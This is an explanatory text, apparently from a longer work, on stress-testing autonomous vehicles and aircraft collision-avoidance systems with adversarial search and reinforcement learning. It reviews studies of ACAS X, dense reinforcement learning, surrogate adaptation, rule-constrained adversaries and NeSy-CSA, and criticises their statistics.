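In the example, the TTC is 30/(25 − 15) = 3 seconds. The tested car can avoid contact by braking gently, at 10²/(2 × 30) = 1.7 metres per second squared. If the other car cuts in only 10 metres ahead, the TTC is 1 second. After a reaction time of half a second, 5 metres remain, and the tested car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake.

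The lowest TTC in an episode can guide a search, just as the distance from the middle of the road guided Indago's regressor. But TTC misses some dangers. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed have an infinite TTC. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the other reacts a second later, they collide 1.1 seconds after the braking began.

Traffic researchers usually call a scenario critical if it ends in a collision or a near miss, whoever is to blame. The system under test is often a conventional controller, such as a cruise control that follows a fixed formula. The methods still apply to reinforcement learning agents, because a conventional controller also chooses an action at every step, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

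### Adaptive stress testing: the most likely path to a failure

A collision is nearly always possible in traffic, because an oncoming driver can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely way in which a failure can happen. Their adversary chooses the disturbances, meaning everything random in the environment, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' steering. If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, the aim is to maximise

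p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

over all sequences that end in a failure. The adversary's reward has three parts:

- a large bonus R_E if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the "miss distance", such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for every step before the end.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so unlikely disturbances lower the total. Suppose the bonus is 100 and an adversary can cause a crash in two ways. Three slightly unusual moves with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 93.8. Two ordinary moves with a probability of 0.9 each, followed by a swerve with a probability of 0.00001, give 88.3. The adversary therefore learns to make the three unusual moves. A run that misses by 50 metres scores below −50, and the adversary can use the miss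 distance to learn which unsuccessful runs came closest.

The most likely single sequence of events may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of 2 in a million, and another can happen in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The method returns the first crash, although the second kind is 500 times as common.

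### Searching for near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. ACAS X warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

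The US aviation authority supplied the system as a finished program that did not reveal its internal state. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was also too complicated for the adversary to control every part explicitly. It chose the random seed for each step instead. The same list of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying its seeds. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

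1. Start the encounter from its fixed initial positions.
2. At each step, either reuse a seed that has led to high rewards or try a new one. The number of seeds tried at a point grows with the number of visits, to about 25 after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a sequence that the search has not stored, continue with random seeds to the end.
4. Update the estimated value of every seed used on the way.
5. After 2,000 runs, return the sequence with the highest total reward.

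With random seeds, the pilots' moves occur at their natural frequency, so a move with a one-in-a-million chance per step has at most a 10% chance of appearing in 2,000 runs of 50 steps. This version of the method is therefore suited to finding failures caused by combinations of fairly common moves, but it can easily miss a failure that depends on a single very rare one.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and, with 1,000 runs per encounter, in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble and the adversary controlled what followed, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters without an adversary, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

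In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to a first instruction. An order to climb then reached an aircraft that was already below the other. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same vertical speed. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

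Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They ran both systems with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for a failure in one and a wide miss in the other. Of 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to a failure by ACAS X alone. When they reversed the roles, 22 led to a failure by TCAS alone. If the systems were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time, so the result is only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer.

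It also doesn't prove that all these failures were avoidable. Once the two systems give different instructions, the pilots can move differently even with the same seed. The adversary may therefore have found seeds for which the pilots in the second simulation happened to fly away from each other.

### Dense reinforcement learning: keeping only the critical steps

To estimate a crash rate from an adversary's tests, the tester has to weight each crash, as in importance sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trains the vehicles around the tested car to create dangerous encounters and keeps the weights needed to recover the real crash rate. For example, if the trained vehicles cut in 5,000 times as often as real drivers, a crash caused by a cut-in counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

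Learning is difficult when a drive consists of thousands of steps. If a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps and a neighbouring car could cause a crash in only 20 of them, ordinary reinforcement learning spreads the credit for a crash over thousands of decisions that had nothing to do with it. Dense reinforcement learning removes the non-critical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns from 20 decisions instead of 6,000. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, describes the removed parts as the long stretches in which other road users behave responsibly. Moments such as a driver running a red light remain.

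The other difficulty is that the weights can vary too much. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios from all the steps at which the adversary departed from natural behaviour. Suppose the adversary changes the probability of a choice that doesn't affect safety from 50% to 60% at each of 200 steps. The weights then vary so much that the tester needs about 3,500 times as many drives for the same accuracy. If the surrounding vehicles drive naturally except at critical moments, the product contains only a few ratios and this problem largely disappears.

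The tests combined a real car with virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that the approach cut the time and cost of testing by a factor of 1,000. If the tested car crashed once in 100,000 drives, estimating its crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 10 million random drives. A thousandfold gain would reduce this to 10,000 drives.

The tester has to decide which moments are critical before knowing how the tested car fails. If the car has an unexpected weakness, such as braking for the shadow of a bridge, the danger arises in a moment that looks harmless, and the surrounding cars do nothing to provoke it. Such crashes occur in the test only as often as they would in normal traffic, so a test of practical length will usually miss them, as with the crashes outside fog in the earlier example.

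### Resilience testing: adapting the surrogate to the agent

A cut-in that is harmless for one car may be critical for another that brakes late. Yet test generators often rely on a surrogate model trained on a different agent. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) correct the surrogate during the test. Their experiments used three standard tasks without road traffic: Cooperative Navigation, Bipedal Walker and Predator-Prey, in which three agents chase a fourth.

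The surrogate f(s) is a network that predicts the chance of failure from the opening of an episode. The test proceeds as follows:

1. With probability ε, draw a random opening and use it.
2. Otherwise, keep drawing until the surrogate predicts a failure probability above 50%.
3. Run the agent and record the result.
4. After every 5,000 tests, train the surrogate on the results so far.

The next table shows how the surrogate changed over 150,000 tests with ε = 0.2, measured on separate random tests of the same agent. The prediction score is calculated as in the DreamTest comparison. Recall is the share of real failures that the surrogate predicted.

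| Task | Prediction score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.081 → 0.156 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 0.119 → 0.592 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.182 → 0.267 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

The surrogate became much more precise in every task, so more of the selected tests failed. In Predator-Prey and Bipedal Walker, however, its recall (the share of failures it detected) fell because it had specialised in the kinds of failure it could predict well. Without any random tests (ε = 0), recall in Bipedal Walker dropped to 4%.

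Yang and colleagues say that the random draws guarantee complete coverage of the failures, but they do so only if testing never ends. With ε = 0.05, a setting they also tried, 150,000 tests include about 7,500 random ones. By the 3/n rule, these could easily miss a kind of failure that occurs in fewer than 1 in 2,500 episodes and that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

For testers who can run only a few tests, the researchers combine three surrogates and mainly adjust their weights. Over 10,000 tests in Cooperative Navigation, the combination's prediction score rose from 0.468 to 0.541, while the single retrained surrogate's rose slightly more, from 0.119 to 0.213. The combination started much higher because one of its three surrogates had already learned from the agent under test, an advantage that a tester with a new agent would not have.

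### An adversary needs rules

An adversary that may do anything will always find a failure. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cruise control that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. If that car may drive backwards on a motorway, no cruise control can be safe, so a crash is not evidence of a fault in the one being tested.

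They therefore give the adversary a ranked list of rules. If it follows them all, its reward at the end of the episode is the margin by which the tested car broke its own safety rule, or a negative number if the car stayed safe. If it breaks a rule, it receives a fixed penalty for that rule and for every lower-ranked one. With a maximum penalty of 10 per rule, an adversary that follows every rule but leaves the tested car 2 metres to spare scores −2, while one that causes a crash by breaking the lowest-ranked rule scores −10. The penalty has the wrong sign in the printed formula, which multiplies a negative number by −M and so would reward the adversary for breaking rules. The accompanying text makes clear that it should lose points.

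In CARLA, the car in front had to keep moving forwards within the speed limit. After about two hours of training, this car made the cruise control fail in 55% of episodes. In another task, a car in the left-hand lane had to be ahead of the tested car before changing lanes, because otherwise it could always ram the tested car from the side. The left-hand car caused a collision in 71% of episodes after 106 episodes of training, and in 76% after 371.

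At least some of the cruise control's failures appear avoidable. In one failed test, both cars started at 12, presumably metres per second, with 15 metres between their front bumpers. The controller failed if this distance fell below 4.7 metres, about one car length. A controller that braked as hard as the car in front and reacted within (15 − 4.7)/12 = 0.86 seconds would have passed.

Qin and colleagues also want to reuse the adversary after each change to the tested software. Replaying a recorded crash may no longer cause one once the car behaves differently, but a trained adversary can react to the new behavior. In a small pursuit game, an adversary trained on a 4-by-4 grid caught its target from 68% of the starting positions. The same adversary succeeded from 70% of them on a 5-by-5 grid and 9% on a 10-by-10 grid, where an adversary that moved at random succeeded from 0.3%.

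Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, added a different restriction, requiring the adversary to make the cars behind it come dangerously close to one another without endangering itself. Those cars used conventional cruise control and a standard formula for changing lanes. The researchers compared their trained adversary with the cross-entropy method, which draws many sets of driving parameters, keeps those that came closest to a failure, and draws the next sets near those. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

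| Scenario and method | Failures per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| One lane, reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes, reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The trained adversary found more failures per run than the simpler method only on the multi-lane road, where it could also steer. The simpler method found more failures per hour in both scenarios. Chang and colleagues conclude that the trained adversary's failures were more realistic, because its driving differed less from that of a normal driver. On the multi-lane road, the difference scores were 0.009 for the trained adversary and 0.087 for the simpler method. But the standard deviations over the four runs were 0.17 and 0.15, so the evidence for this is weak.

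### Realistic behaviour depends on traffic data

A manoeuvre can be legal but so rare that no developer should design for it. Lee and colleagues point out that ACAS X could prevent more collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would then also give them more unnecessary warnings. To make such a trade-off, a developer needs data on how often the manoeuvre happens.

The aircraft study used a model of pilots' behaviour learned from radar recordings of the entire US airspace. CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the *Nature* study, says the traffic data for Mcity's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors record the speed and direction of each road user.

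Such data contain few examples of the dangerous maneuvers that matter most for testing. If the sensors record 100,000 cars and none makes a certain dangerous turn, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Any error in these frequencies carries over directly to the estimated crash rate. If all the crashes follow cut-ins and drivers cut in three times as often as in the data, the tested car will crash three times as often as estimated. Running more simulations does not correct this error. Drivers elsewhere may also behave differently from those in Michigan.

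A model can also be unrealistic in ways that more recordings of the same kind would not correct. In the aircraft study, the simulated pilots did not hear the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful, so the model overestimated the frequency of sudden manoeuvres. The simulated pilots also always obeyed the system's instructions after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures that begin with a pilot ignoring an instruction or with a faulty measurement.

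### NeSy-CSA: why was the scenario critical?

A list of collisions does not tell a developer what they have in common. Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *NeSy-CSA*, use a language model together with ordinary program code to explain individual failures:

1. The language model proposes possible causes, such as the distance between two vehicles, and writes code to measure each one.
2. A statistical filter keeps only those that differ clearly between failed and successful episodes. In CARLA, this reduced 13 candidates to 3.
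3. The language model divides the explanation into smaller tasks and writes code for those that a program can calculate and check. It answers the others itself, using the earlier results.
4. The final answer names the scenario parameters responsible and the direction in which to change them.

To check an explanation, the researchers changed the named parameters by up to 30% of their range and ran the scenario again. The table shows how often the failure disappeared. The baselines were three simpler ways of asking a language model for the cause.

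| Environment | Share of recorded scenarios that failed | Fixed, best baseline | Fixed, NeSy-CSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 3% | 71% | 99.5% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 11% | 59% | 69% |
| Bipedal Walker | 12% | 80% | 87% |
| CARLA | 7% | 54% | 61% |

Chu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.32% for NeSy-CSA, measured in percentage points against the average baseline. Against the best baseline in each environment, the average improvement is 13 points. In CARLA, the best baseline varied by about 7 points between its three runs, as much as NeSy-CSA's lead over it.

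The experiment lacks an important control. Only 7% of the recorded CARLA scenarios failed, so a large change to almost any parameter might turn a failing scenario into a passing one. Changing randomly chosen parameters by the same amount would show how much of the 61% is due to the explanation. Even a correct explanation of this kind describes what made the situation difficult, not necessarily what the agent did wrong.

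The paper's own Cooperative Navigation example shows another weakness. Three agents had to reach their landmarks, and one stopped 0.22 away when the limit was 0.2. NeSy-CSA correctly identified this distance as the main cause of the failure, while two of the baselines identified as causes a collision that had not happened and an agent that had reached its landmark. But the distance only describes the failure, so a developer would still have to find out why the agent stopped short.
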